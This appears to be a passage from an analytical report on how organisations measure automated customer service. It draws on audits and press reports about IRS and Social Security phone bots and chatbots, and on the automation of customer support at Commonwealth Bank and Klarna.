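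The IRS later shrank from about 102,000 employees to about 74,000 during 2025, which made it harder to meet the target. Hussein (2026), in *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff*, reports that most taxpayers still got their refunds without much delay in the 2026 filing season, and that the Taxpayer Advocate partly credited automation. But the IRS answered only 59% of calls on the main lines, 34% on the lines for debts and other compliance matters, and 19% on the line for identity theft victims. More than 500,000 of these victims faced an average wait of about 20 months. Automation helped people with simple returns much more than people who needed someone to look into a problem.

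### A replacement that keeps slipping

The IRS began looking for a better measure in 2023. It told the Taxpayer Advocate Service that it would test one in fiscal year 2025 and introduce it in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September 2026.

Johnson and Holtzblatt recount that the IRS hired only two-thirds of the phone staff it needed for the 2026 filing season and lowered its target for the level of service from 85% to 70%. Shortly afterwards, its chief executive announced that the agency would stop using that measure. There were good reasons to drop it, but the timing made it harder for outsiders to see how much service had declined. On 26 January 2026 the IRS replaced it with the "Assistor Service Rate", which adds live chats with staff to the old calculation.

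The IRS also proposed a broader "Customer Response Rate", to start by 1 October 2026. As the agency describes it in Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the calculation would be roughly:

customer response rate = (calls and live chats answered + paper cases closed) / (calls and live chats received + paper cases received)

This would fix one fault of the old measure. The agency could no longer easily raise its score by moving staff from paper to phones, because it would then close fewer paper cases. But the IRS calls the result the percentage of "taxpayer inquiries resolved", even though it would count a call as resolved once staff had answered it. Someone who got through three times and still had the same problem would add three resolved inquiries. The Taxpayer Advocate Service objected that the measure must show whether the taxpayer's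 issue was resolved, not just whether the taxpayer could communicate with an employee, a voice bot or a chatbot.

The measure doesn't appear to have taken effect. In August 2026, the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Improve Automation and Metrics to Enhance the Taxpayer Experience* reported that the IRS was still developing it. If IRS leaders approve, the agency may start collecting baseline figures in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October. There has been no public sign that it has started.

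The Taxpayer Advocate Service had separately asked the IRS to measure whether chatbots and voice bots resolve people's issues. The IRS replied that it already surveyed the people who used them.

### A survey that nobody read

The inspector general (TIGTA) examined one such survey in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (June 2026), which covers the part of the IRS that deals with unpaid tax and missing returns. In December 2021 this department introduced a chatbot that lets taxpayers choose from a list of options or, in English, type into a search box. The chatbot gives preset answers and uses no generative AI. Taxpayers can move from the chatbot to a live chat with a member of staff.

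The chatbot asked taxpayers who finished without going on to a staff member two questions about whether the information had been helpful. It then told them, "We are collecting the information to help improve our service." When the auditors asked for the results, officials said they neither collected nor reviewed the answers.

Some taxpayers presumably noticed that the answer was useless and said so, but the IRS threw the reports away. The survey may even have done harm, because a taxpayer who had just answered "no" had less reason to complain to anyone else.

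This seems to conflict with what the IRS told the Taxpayer Advocate Service, but the two statements may be about different surveys. The IRS described a survey that asks whether the user was satisfied, whether the bot was easy to use and whether it helped, and that has room for comments. The survey the auditors examined had no room for comments. The IRS has several chatbots, so it may read the survey answers from some of them.

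In September 2022, the IRS stopped surveying people who used live chat, and by December 2025 it still had not sent a replacement survey to the White House budget office for approval. Federal rules require agencies to survey the users of services like these and act on the results.

### Counting live chats

The IRS's statistics on live chats were unreliable. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allows only three. IRS technicians thought staff were leaving finished chats open, which distorted the calculation. Staff were also supposed to give every finished chat one code for how it ended, but some chats got several codes and others got none. For 2023 and 2024, the reports showed 635,684 codes for 613,056 chats. Managers knew the totals didn't match but hadn't investigated why.

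With that warning, TIGTA calculated that 46% of live chats were resolved and 54%, or 345,503, were not. These were chats with human staff, or attempts to reach them, so the 54% is not a failure rate for the chatbot. It breaks down as follows:

| How the unresolved chat ended | Number, 2023–24 |
|---|---|
| The taxpayer left before reaching staff | 136,838 |
| One side left the chat or lost the connection | 127,288 |
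| Staff told the taxpayer to phone instead | 81,377 |

The true share could be higher or lower. Some people who left a chat may already have had their answer. But the code for a resolved chat also covered taxpayers whom staff had sent to another part of the IRS, and some of them may not have got help there.

The IRS left abandoned chats, the first row of the table, out of its performance analysis. Excluding them raises the resolved share from 46% to 58%. The number of abandoned chats roughly tripled, from about 34,000 in the last eleven months of 2023 to 103,000 in 2024. More people may have used the service, and waits may also have grown. Managers who looked only at chats that reached staff would have missed the increase.

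The 81,377 taxpayers whom staff told to phone had to call the collection line, which isn't one of the 33 lines that the 88% figure covers. Callers to the IRS's compliance lines, which include the collection line, waited 19 minutes on average in the 2024 filing season. A taxpayer could therefore give up on a chat and then on a call to the collection line without affecting any figure that the IRS publicised.

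The IRS expanded the chat programme and made live chat permanent in June 2025 without having assessed whether it worked. A 2023 plan stated that new live chat features had saved time for taxpayers and employees, and an internal document attributed a fall in phone calls to the chatbot. Both claims may be true, but the agency had done no analysis to support them, and calls would also fall if some taxpayers gave up.

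### Auditors who called and typed

The auditors learned more by using the services themselves. TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed Taxpayers May Not Receive the Service They Expect* (2025) describes 412 test calls they made to 103 IRS phone lines in early 2024. They spent 30 minutes or more on hold on 18 of the lines, and the IRS disconnected them on 28. The IRS had said it offered callbacks on 97% of its lines. The callbacks worked well, but only 13.5% of calls got the offer.

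They later listened to a random sample of 200 recorded calls, drawn from nearly 3.8 million on five lines. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone* (2026) reports that 26% fell short on quality. Staff gave inaccurate information in 14 calls, and in 22 the call dropped, the employee ended it too soon or a promised transfer didn't happen. The old measure would have caught none of these problems, because three of the five lines were main lines, where it counted any call that reached a person as a success, and it excluded the other two, which were compliance lines. The IRS's own reviewers had also been listening to calls, and they repeatedly reported similar problems from October 2020 to July 2025. The agency therefore knew what was wrong, but its usual remedy, corrective training for individual employees, hadn't stopped the problems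 from recurring.

The chatbot was easier to test. In March 2025, TIGTA's auditors typed 53 terms into its search box. For 44 of them, the bot either didn't recognise the term or gave a poor answer. When the auditors typed "Debit Card", it repeated its opening list of options. For some terms it displayed computer code, and for others it sent them to another web page where they would have had to search further. The Spanish version had no search box.

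The auditors also followed 206 paths through the bot's menus and found 29 responses that needed improvement. Some had broken links, and one offered a downloadable form without explaining how to fill it in. The menus worked much better than the search box. Neither result shows how often the bot failed real taxpayers, because the auditors didn't weight the terms and paths by how often people used them. They also didn't test the department's voice bots, which let callers set up payment plans by phone.

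Any IRS employee could have typed the same words at any time in the three years since the launch, and ordinary link-checking software would have caught the broken links. Managers read one live chat per employee each month, so they were checking their staff's work more closely than the chatbot's. A chatbot with preset answers is also about as easy to test as a chatbot can be, since the same choices always lead to the same reply. If a chatbot composes its own answers, a tester who gets a good reply can't be sure that a taxpayer will get the same one later.

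The auditors told the IRS about the chatbot's faults in June 2025. The agency agreed with all nine recommendations in the final report and said it had already corrected the broken links and poor answers. It has asked its supplier to add a comment box to the survey and a search box to the Spanish version. It made vaguer promises about measurement, saying it will "identify options" for checking its data and "evaluate" possible performance measures and a live chat survey.

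The auditors have reason to test the chatbot again. In 2023 they found ten IRS phone lines that didn't play callers on hold a legally required warning about scams, and the IRS said it had updated all ten. When the auditors called back in 2024, two of the ten still didn't play it.

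## The US Social Security phone bot

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to about 74 million Americans, most of them retired or disabled. Its national helpline, known as the 800 number, received about 94 million calls in the year to September 2025, almost as many as the IRS received. Like taxpayers, these callers can't go to another agency. More than a third of recipients said in a survey that they couldn't afford necessities such as food or housing without their benefits, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*.

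In April 2025, SSA put a bot at the front of its helpline. Callers hear "How can I help you today?" and say what they want. They can try saying "agent" to reach a person. The bot has answers to 74 common questions. An older phone menu already handled routine tasks such as ordering a replacement Medicare card, and SSA counts calls to either system as automated.

SSA had worked on such a bot under President Biden. Former officials told KFF Health News that the agency had tested it and judged it not ready. Marcela Escobar-Alava, then the chief information officer, wanted to clean up the policy information the bot relied on before launch. She described the new leadership's approach as "let's go fast and fix it later". SSA didn't answer KFF's questions, so this account gives only the former officials' side.

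One early caller, John McGing, had worked for the agency. He wanted to know how to keep his son from being overpaid, since the government can later reclaim overpayments. The bot kept giving him stock answers to other questions, and pressing keys did nothing. Eventually it malfunctioned and put him through to an employee.

Fixing a system after launch can work if the operator learns which answers are failing. A December 2025 audit of the helpline showed that SSA's published figures were poorly suited to identifying them.

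### Where the calls went

The audit began with a dispute over waiting times. Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted the agency's figures, and she and the commissioner, Frank Bisignano, agreed that the agency's inspector general should check them. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) sorts the year's calls by how they ended:

| Result | Calls, year to September 2025 | Share |
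|---|---|---|
| Automation handled the call | 35 million | 37% |
| Staff handled the call | 33 million | 35% |
| The call was abandoned | 23 million | 25% |
| The caller got a busy signal | 3 million | 3% |

The first two rows add up to the 68 million callers SSA says it "served", 65% more than in the previous year. All of that increase came from automation. Automated calls rose from about 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million, or about 31 million more over a year, while the total rose by about 27 million. On these figures, staff served about 4 million fewer callers than the year before. The auditors didn't check the earlier year's data, which came from a different phone system.

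The 2.9 million is also too high. Until April 2025, SSA counted each automated response as a call, so a caller who asked about a replacement card and then for a local office's address counted as two calls. The agency then corrected its method, but the yearly total still includes the earlier months. In September, after the correction, automation handled 1.6 million calls, according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, published by AARP, a lobby group for older Americans. That is still more than five times the old monthly average. If automation had handled 1.6 million calls every month, SSA would have served about 52 million callers, an increase of 27% instead of 65%. This estimate is rough because people called more in early 2025, after Congress raised benefits for some retired public workers.

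The audit's count of abandoned calls is also inconsistent. It lists 21.3 million calls abandoned in the queue over the year and another 3.8 million abandoned in the automated system from May to September alone. These add up to 25.1 million, more than the 23 million in the table. The double counting of automated responses may be the reason, since it would leave too few calls for the other rows.

### What counts as "handled"

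If a caller asks the bot about a disability claim, hears something irrelevant and hangs up, SSA almost certainly counts the call as handled. The audit defines a call as handled by automation if the automated system served the caller and the call didn't go on to staff. A caller abandons the system only by disconnecting without having given a response or completed a task, and this caller has given a response. The auditors don't discuss this case directly, but their definitions don't require the answer to be relevant or correct.

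The bot's script makes such endings more likely. AARP called the helpline about 25 times in autumn 2025 and on one call asked how to estimate a benefit. The bot recommended the agency's website in general terms and added, "If you're finished, feel free to hang up." When the tester repeated the question, the bot gave a slightly more useful answer, mostly about applying for benefits, and again said the tester could hang up. A caller who hung up after the first answer would have been counted in the 35 million.

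AARP made too few calls to estimate a failure rate, but it found specific weaknesses. The bot couldn't answer some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate programme for people with little money. Kristen Dama, a lawyer at a legal aid organisation in Philadelphia, told AARP about a client who asked whether the agency had processed a challenge to an overpayment. The bot replied with information about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships. It cut other clients off once it had classed their question as answered.

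Callers could easily notice these failures. They would have more trouble noticing when the bot gave them a general rule that didn't apply to their case, and might learn of the mistake only when a letter arrived demanding money back.

### A survey for half the callers

SSA had a survey that could have caught some of these failures. After a call, SSA asked people how satisfied they were, whether the employee had been clear and respectful, and whether the agency had resolved their issue. Over the year, 87% of respondents said SSA had resolved their issue on the first contact. But SSA didn't offer the survey to callers who dealt only with the automated system, who by the agency's count were just over half of the people it served.

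The 87% therefore doesn't measure whether the bot worked. If the survey respondents were typical of everyone who spoke to staff, staff resolved about 29 million calls. Adding the automated calls gives a total between 29 million, if automation resolved none of them, and 63 million, if it resolved them all. On that assumption, SSA resolved somewhere between 31% and 68% of all 94 million calls.

The survey also missed many of the bot's failures with callers who did reach a person. McGing eventually got through, so he might have received the survey, but its questions were about the employee and the outcome. If the employee had solved his problem, he could truthfully have given good ratings to a call that began badly. SSA didn't ask callers whether the bot had helped. The IRS at least asked some of its chatbot users that question, though it ignored their answers.

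The agency instead collected comments about automated service through its website, which also takes feedback on every other kind of service, including calls that staff handled. To report a bad answer from the bot, a caller has to hang up, go online and find the right page. People who phone because they struggle with the website are unlikely to do that, and they may be the ones who need the bot most.

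SSA also told the auditors that it routinely reviews transcripts of calls, including calls with the automated system, and uses them to improve its answers. This is a much better way to find failures because it doesn't depend on complaints. It resembles the BBN team's method, except that software can now produce the transcripts. A reviewer would easily spot the reply about railroad pensions, but would find it harder to catch a plausible answer that was wrong for a particular caller without checking that person's file.

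The transcript reviews may have worked. Dama, who had plenty of complaints about the bot, said it had improved dramatically since its launch. But the auditors don't say how many calls SSA reviews, how it chooses them or how often the bot gets the answer wrong.

### Average speed of answer

The figure that SSA promoted most was the "average speed of answer". The agency had used it for years before the bot arrived. *Improve the National 800 Number Service*, a federal performance plan, set a target of 12 minutes by September 2025. As the Social Security Administration defines it in its public data:

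average speed of answer = total time that answered calls spent in the queue / number of calls answered by staff

This leaves out abandoned calls and time spent with the bot. When the expected wait exceeds five minutes, SSA offers to call back. A caller who accepts the first offer counts as answered with zero wait, however long the callback takes.

Most callers accept. During the year, staff answered 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on hold and reached 23.8 million by calling them back. Those who held waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. If every callback counts as zero, the average is:

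(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) / 33.1 ≈ 17 minutes

This is close to the official average, which the auditors give as 15 minutes and Nextgov as 15.9. The people who waited on hold waited more than three times as long as the published average. The people who took callbacks waited 108.6 minutes on average, and including that time gives:

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 108.6) / 33.1 ≈ 95 minutes

The average speed of answer can therefore improve even when nobody gets help sooner. Callers who waited on hold were 28% of those who reached staff. If that share had fallen to 20% because more people chose callbacks, the average would have dropped from 17 minutes to 12, even if every hold and callback had taken as long as before.

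The 95-minute figure better measures how long it took to reach a person, but it overstates the burden, because people waiting for a callback can cook dinner or do some work instead of listening on hold. If a minute of waiting for a callback is a fifth as burdensome as a minute on hold, the average burden equals about 32 minutes on hold. If it is a tenth as burdensome, the average equals about 24. Using the official figure as a measure of burden amounts to assuming that waiting for a callback is no burden.

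Waiting for a callback is some burden, because the caller has to keep the phone at hand and be free to talk when it rings. SSA kept no record of the waits it had estimated for people who accepted callbacks, so it couldn't check whether it called them on time. Its system tries to reach a caller three times and then stops. If staff don't get to a callback by the end of the day, SSA cancels it instead of carrying it over, and counts the call as "abandoned".

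*Social Security says agents answer the toll-free phone line in 8 minutes*, a CNN report by Luhby, describes Scotty Davis, a 66-year-old in Maine who spent about six hours on the phone in the summer of 2025 trying to make an appointment about his retirement claim. He said he once asked for a callback, but it never came. He gave up on the phone and went to his local office, where an employee solved the problem within five minutes. The average speed of answer did not count the calls he abandoned while on hold.

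### Accurate figures and missing ones

The inspector general concluded that the Social Security Administration's (SSA's) published phone figures were accurate and that its service had improved. The auditors had recalculated the monthly figures from the phone system's data and got the same results. SSA announced the conclusions in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, where it called the average speed of answer the "average wait time".

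The improvement was real, and it shows in the less flattering measures too:

| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 min | 30 min | 7 min |
| Average wait on hold | 51 min | 100 min | 19 min |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 min | 152 min | 62 min |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

The bot probably accounts for only part of the improvement. The number of employees available for the helpline fell from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 by June. In July, SSA began assigning about 1,000 staff a day from its local offices to the phones, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. A union official told Luhby that people at the local offices "are not being served" as a result. The agency replied that service there was much the same, but the auditors didn't examine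 service at the local offices.

Critics objected mainly to the numbers SSA had stopped publishing. In spring 2025, its website showed callback waits and live waiting times. By July the agency had removed both, keeping the average speed of answer and adding the number of calls handled by automation. Bisignano told a House committee that the waiting times were "discouraging" and might put people off calling. That is a reasonable worry about someone who needs help and sees a two-hour wait, but the same person could also use the live figures to choose a quieter time to call. SSA still collected those figures for its own use.

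The inspector general had planned to publish a combined figure. In March 2026, The Washington Post reported that a draft of the audit included a "total wait time" to reach an employee, which ranged from 46 minutes to over two hours during 2025. The figure no longer appeared in the draft after the agency reviewed it, according to Common Dreams. The Post relied on the file's version history, according to The New Republic's *Trump Team Changed a Report to Hide How Bad DOGE Made Things*.

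The deleted measure was probably the blend of holds and callbacks described above, because calculating that blend from the published figures gives a similar range. In September, the average speed of answer was 7 minutes and the average hold was 19 minutes, which implies that about 37% of the callers who reached staff had held. The other 63% waited 62 minutes for a callback, so the overall average was 46 minutes. The same calculation for January gives about two and a quarter hours.

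Auditors routinely show drafts to the agency they are auditing, so the review wasn't improper in itself. Social Security Works' *Trump is Illegally Undermining Oversight of His Social Security Sabotage* (2026), a statement by an advocacy group, calls the change a clear violation of the inspector general's independence. The reports don't establish who asked for the deletion or why. A patient reader can still find the waits for holds and callbacks in the final audit, but it no longer includes the one number that answered the senator's question.

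### The helpline in 2026

Service seems to have improved further. In a letter to Senator Susan Collins, the Social Security Administration reported that the helpline answered 75% of calls from October 2025 to April 2026, up from 48% in the same months a year earlier. The average speed of answer fell from 20.3 to 8.4 minutes. For July 2026, the Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average of 0.6 minutes and no busy signals for four months. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives an average of 5.6 minutes for the year to September and reports that call routing and automation handled 40% of calls.

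The agency lost staff over the same period. Romig and O'Connor (2026), in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, put the loss at about 7,500 employees, or 13%, in the year to January 2026. Kathleen Romig, a former SSA official and persistent critic of the agency, said in The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* that she hoped she was wrong but found such a dramatic improvement hard to believe.

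An average of 0.6 minutes could mean that everyone waited about 36 seconds, or that 3% of callers held for 20 minutes and the other 97% took callbacks, which might have come in ten minutes or two hours. If the queues really have shrunk, one would expect something closer to the first case, because SSA offers callbacks only when the expected wait is more than five minutes. The average wait for a callback would settle the question, but the August announcement doesn't include it.

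The agency also changed its point of comparison. In May, the Social Security Administration (2026) compared its latest figure with 42 minutes, the figure for the worst month of fiscal year 2024. In August it used 34 minutes, the average for October to April of that fiscal year, and in October it used 28 minutes, the average for the whole year. Only the October comparison compared one full year with another.

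The word "resolved" has been stretched in a similar way. In January, the Social Security Administration (2026) said that improved technology allowed 90% of calls to be "resolved" through self-service or callbacks. The audit found that in the year to September 2025, automated calls and callbacks made up 86% of the calls that SSA counted as served, but only 63% of all the calls it received. The 90% is probably also a share of served calls, slightly higher because automation and callbacks had grown. If so, it leaves out everyone who gave up and counts every caller the bot "handled" as having had their problem solved.

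As of late August 2026, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Audit Reports* (2026) listed no audits of phone service for the year, so no second audit had followed the first. The first audit covered only calls to the national helpline, but SSA has since extended automated service to people who call any of its local offices.

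## Commonwealth Bank and Klarna: two companies that changed course

Commonwealth Bank (CBA) is Australia's largest bank, and Klarna is a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay later. Their customers can go elsewhere, unlike taxpayers and benefit claimants, so both companies had more reason than a government agency to care when automated service let people down. Each automated part of its customer service and later changed its mind about how many people it needed. CBA did so within weeks, under pressure from its employees. Klarna took more than a year and has said little about how it discovered the problem.

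### A voice bot and 45 jobs

In June 2025, CBA put a voice bot on its customer enquiries line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot works out what each caller wants and passes the call to a specialist when necessary. In late July the bank announced job cuts. The Finance Sector Union's *Voice bot to replace CBA jobs* put the total at 90 and linked 45 of the cuts to the bot. Reuters (2025) reported that the bank confirmed the 45 cuts and said its investments meant "some roles and work can change".

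The bank's case rested on a claim that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, a figure reported in the Finance Sector Union's *We're disputing CBA's anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work*. The union complained there that the bank had given no evidence for the figure and wouldn't explain how it had chosen which jobs to cut.

For a bank of this size, 2,000 calls a week is very few. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that CBA's contact centre takes about 50,000 phone calls a day, so the bot would have removed less than 1% of them. If demand rose by 1% for unrelated reasons, the centre would receive 3,500 more calls over a seven-day week, and staff would have 1,500 more to answer even if the bot had removed as many as the bank said.

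The 2,000 calls a week also probably didn't amount to 45 jobs. Information Age puts the bank's contact-centre staff at 2,400. If they shared 50,000 calls a day equally, 2,000 calls a week would be the work of about 14 people, or 19 if the centre only took calls on weekdays. This estimate is rough because some callers never reach staff and some staff answer messages instead of calls. The bot may also have shortened the calls it passed on, and the bank would have needed savings of that kind to justify cutting the other jobs.

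Staff gave a different account, telling the union that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union asked members for more such accounts, including any increase in customer complaints, and said members considered the bank's claim "an outright lie". Rising calls don't prove that the bank lied, since the total can rise even while a bot handles some of them.

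CBA could have settled the question by letting a random tenth of callers skip the bot, then comparing what share of each group reached staff and what share rang again within a few days. None of the published accounts mentions a test like this.

### What the bank conceded

The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, before a hearing due on the 25th, CBA withdrew the cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were not redundant. It apologised to the employees, said it should have been more thorough, and began reviewing its internal processes. According to the union, the employees could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment.

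The bank did not say that the bot had failed, that calls had risen or that the figure of 2,000 was wrong. The most specific explanation comes from the Finance Sector Union. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the union reports that management admitted it hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. If this is accurate, the bank knew about the increase but expected it to pass. In *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, the union also accused the bank of "trying to dress up job cuts as innovation". The bank's concessions don't establish whether that was its motive.

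Neither side published figures on how often the bot understood callers or sent them to the right place. Some of the extra calls may have come from misrouted callers ringing back, or the increase may have had nothing to do with the bot. The reversal is good evidence that CBA misjudged how many staff it needed, but weak evidence that the bot worked badly.

### If the staff had already left

CBA's phone system presumably counted its calls, and its payroll would have shown the overtime, so the bank hardly needed staff to tell it how many calls it was getting. The problem arose at the last step of reporting, when managers interpreted the figures. Staff made the bank look again, and they had a strong reason to press the point because their own jobs were at stake. The union gave them a way to do so without relying on their managers.

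People whose jobs are at risk also have a reason to exaggerate. But the bank could easily check claims about overtime and about team leaders answering calls, and it backed down before the hearing.

If the 45 had left in July, more than 2,300 colleagues would have remained to take the extra calls and complain about them. The bank would probably still have learned that it was short of staff, but it would have had to recruit and train replacements instead of cancelling the planned cuts. A much larger cut could have hidden the problem. Suppose 10,000 callers a week ask for a person and 9,800 get through. The bank cuts staff heavily, demand rises to 10,300, and the remaining employees can answer only 9,300. A manager who counts answered calls will see a fall of 500 and may credit the bot for it, although demand rose by 300 and 1,000 callers hung up.

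Overtime prevents this mistake because staff answer the extra calls, so the calls appear in the figures and raise the wage bill. It also spares customers a longer wait. CBA's employees were therefore bearing some of the consequences of the bank's error while reporting it.

### Klarna's first month

Klarna launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. On 27 February, after one month, Klarna announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that they finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. The company expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

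The figure of 700 is a plausible measure of workload. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours, or 600 hours a month for each of 700 people. A full-time employee works perhaps 160 hours a month, so each would have to handle nearly four chats at once. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, said in Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* that human agents often had several chats open, which he thought was the main reason they were slower.

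The fall in repeat inquiries is more informative than the containment rate, though it can also partly reflect customers giving up. Klarna didn't say how soon a customer had to return for the inquiry to count as a repeat, or whether a phone call after a failed chat counted. It also didn't say whether it had compared the assistant with humans answering the same kinds of question. One month is too short to catch mistakes that surface on a later bill.

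Siemiatkowski recalled that, before the launch, a bug left a few thousand Klarna customers unaware that they were talking to AI. His team read the transcripts and thought the assistant was doing very well. This accidental blind test was useful because it included conversations that nobody had complained about. But the reviewers worked for Klarna, which wanted to launch the product, and Siemiatkowski gave no error rate.

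He also said that roughly 30% of customers didn't use the assistant, most often because they began by typing "Agent" to ask for a person. He attributed this largely to years of bad chatbots at other companies, and he expected people to change their minds once they had tried a better one. Klarna could have tested this by checking whether customers were less likely to type "Agent" after they had used its assistant.

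An outside engineer, Gergely Orosz, tried the assistant at the time and wrote about it in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot*. He found it underwhelming but praised it for not making things up. It repeated the help pages and soon passed him to a person.

### "Lower quality"

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna would recruit people so that customers could always speak to a human. Many people, including Ivanova (2025) in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, took the remark to mean that the AI approach had lowered quality.

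His remarks are less clear than that. He was speaking about how Klarna had organised its customer service, and went on to say the company would invest in "the quality of the human support". According to CX Dive, one aim of the recruitment was to replace thousands of outsourced workers, so he may have been criticising cheap outsourced support as much as the assistant. He didn't say what had got worse, by how much or since when.

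Klarna published no figures showing a decline. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, it claimed that there had been "no drop in consumer satisfaction" since the assistant arrived, as CX Dive (2025) later noted. In May, a spokesperson said that the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, that repeat issues were down 25%, and that response times had improved by 82%. All three figures match the announcement of February 2024, which gave the last as a fall from 11 minutes to two. Klarna may have measured everything again and got the same results, but it looks more like the spokesperson was repeating the first month's figures. If so, those figures couldn't have shown a later decline.

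Both of Klarna's statements could be true, because satisfaction with an assistant can match satisfaction with humans while service gets worse. In an invented example, two-thirds of questions are easy and one-third are hard. Human staff satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 60% of those with hard ones, or 80% overall. An assistant then takes all the easy questions and satisfies 80% of those customers:

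| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: humans answer everything | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| After: the assistant takes easy questions | 80% | 60% | 73% |

The assistant's 80% equals the old human average and is 20 points higher than the humans' new score. The operator can truthfully report that the assistant is on par with human agents or better, even though one in ten customers with easy questions has gone from satisfied to dissatisfied.

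The questions Klarna's customers asked probably divided in roughly this way. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that many were simple and repetitive, and that customers had complained about generic answers to more complicated ones, though she didn't say how many complaints there were. To detect a decline, Klarna would have needed to compare satisfaction or resolution for the same type of question before and after the launch, including customers who ended up with a person.

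Klarna may well have had the data. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes a survey in which customers say, after a chat or phone call with first-line support, whether it resolved their issue and how satisfied they were. This lets the user decide whether the contact succeeded, which should happen more often. But the report doesn't give the survey's results.

Klarna couldn't easily have noticed a decline by watching for customers leaving, either. Its active users grew 32% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, so new customers would have hidden the loss of many old ones.

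### The assistant stayed

The figure of 700 in accounts of Klarna's chatbot was an estimate of workload, although the popular version of the story is that Klarna replaced 700 employees, found that the chatbot didn't work and hired them back. Siemiatkowski said in 2024 that outside firms employed the agents and could move them to other clients, and that as far as he knew nobody had lost their job. CX Dive does report that Klarna laid off workers that year. Klarna's own workforce fell from about 5,500 to under 3,000, which Computer Weekly attributes to people leaving without being replaced.

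The return to humans also started small, with two freelance agents in the new scheme when Siemiatkowski spoke to Bloomberg. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left and was "very much still AI-first".

Meanwhile, the assistant took on more work. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Some of the increase from 700 probably reflects Klarna's growing number of customers. By the end of the year, the assistant was available in more than 25 markets, and customers could ask for a human or a callback if it couldn't help.

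Company accounts give a less dramatic picture of the savings:

| Period | Klarna's customer service and operations costs |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million |
| 2023 | $240 million |
| 2024 | $203 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $50 million (up from $42 million a year earlier) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $58 million (up from $51 million a year earlier) |

The yearly figures come from Klarna's share prospectus, which Fintech Takes examined. Customer service and operations costs fell by 16% in 2023, before the assistant existed, and by 15% in 2024, when it handled most chats. The assistant may have kept the decline going after other savings ran out, but the totals alone don't show that it made much difference. Costs then began to rise, and in the second quarter of 2026 they were 14% higher than a year earlier, according to Klarna (2026). They grew faster than the number of active customers,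 which rose 8%, but more slowly than revenue, which rose 27%. Because the category combines customer service with operations, it doesn't show how much of the increase went on human support. The announcement doesn't include any information about service quality.

Klarna had a reason to emphasise its savings from AI in 2024 and 2025 because it was preparing to go public. The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reports that the company listed in New York in September 2025 at a valuation of $15 billion. Leggett suspected that the timing of the listing influenced how hard Klarna pushed automation.

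In November 2026, Klarna announced a personal assistant that will do more than customer service. According to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), it will find and buy products for customers through WhatsApp or iMessage. The company has opened a waiting list. Some of the assistant's mistakes should be easier to detect than a bad answer in a chat, because a customer who receives the wrong item is likely to return it. Klarna will still have to distinguish those returns from returns of correct items that customers disliked.

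### What front-line staff can report

CBA reversed its decision about a month after announcing it, while Klarna took about 15 months from its first announcement to Siemiatkowski's admission. The cases differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to one cause, but the position of the staff probably mattered. CBA employed the people who took the extra calls, and they could challenge a specific number and a specific decision. Klarna's agents mostly worked for contractors, so if they noticed that the assistant handled certain questions badly, they had to tell their own employer, which might not pass it on.

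Klarna seems to have recognised the value of such reports. Its spokesperson told CX Dive that the new human role would combine customer service with "real-time product feedback". The annual report describes a system in which each suggested improvement has a stated problem, a proposed solution, a person responsible and evidence of success. Klarna sorts complaints by cause and reports on them every month. In 2025 it launched an "AI CEO Hotline", where customers give feedback to an AI modelled on Siemiatkowski and language models pick out the main themes. These arrangements are sensible for the later stages of reporting, but they still depend on a customer or an employee speaking up first.

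Front-line staff are well placed to notice some failures. They hear from callers whom a bot has sent to the wrong department and from customers who have already tried the assistant twice. They also know when their workload is growing. But they don't hear from people who gave up or believed a wrong answer. As a system handles more conversations without transferring them to staff, staff see fewer of its mistakes.

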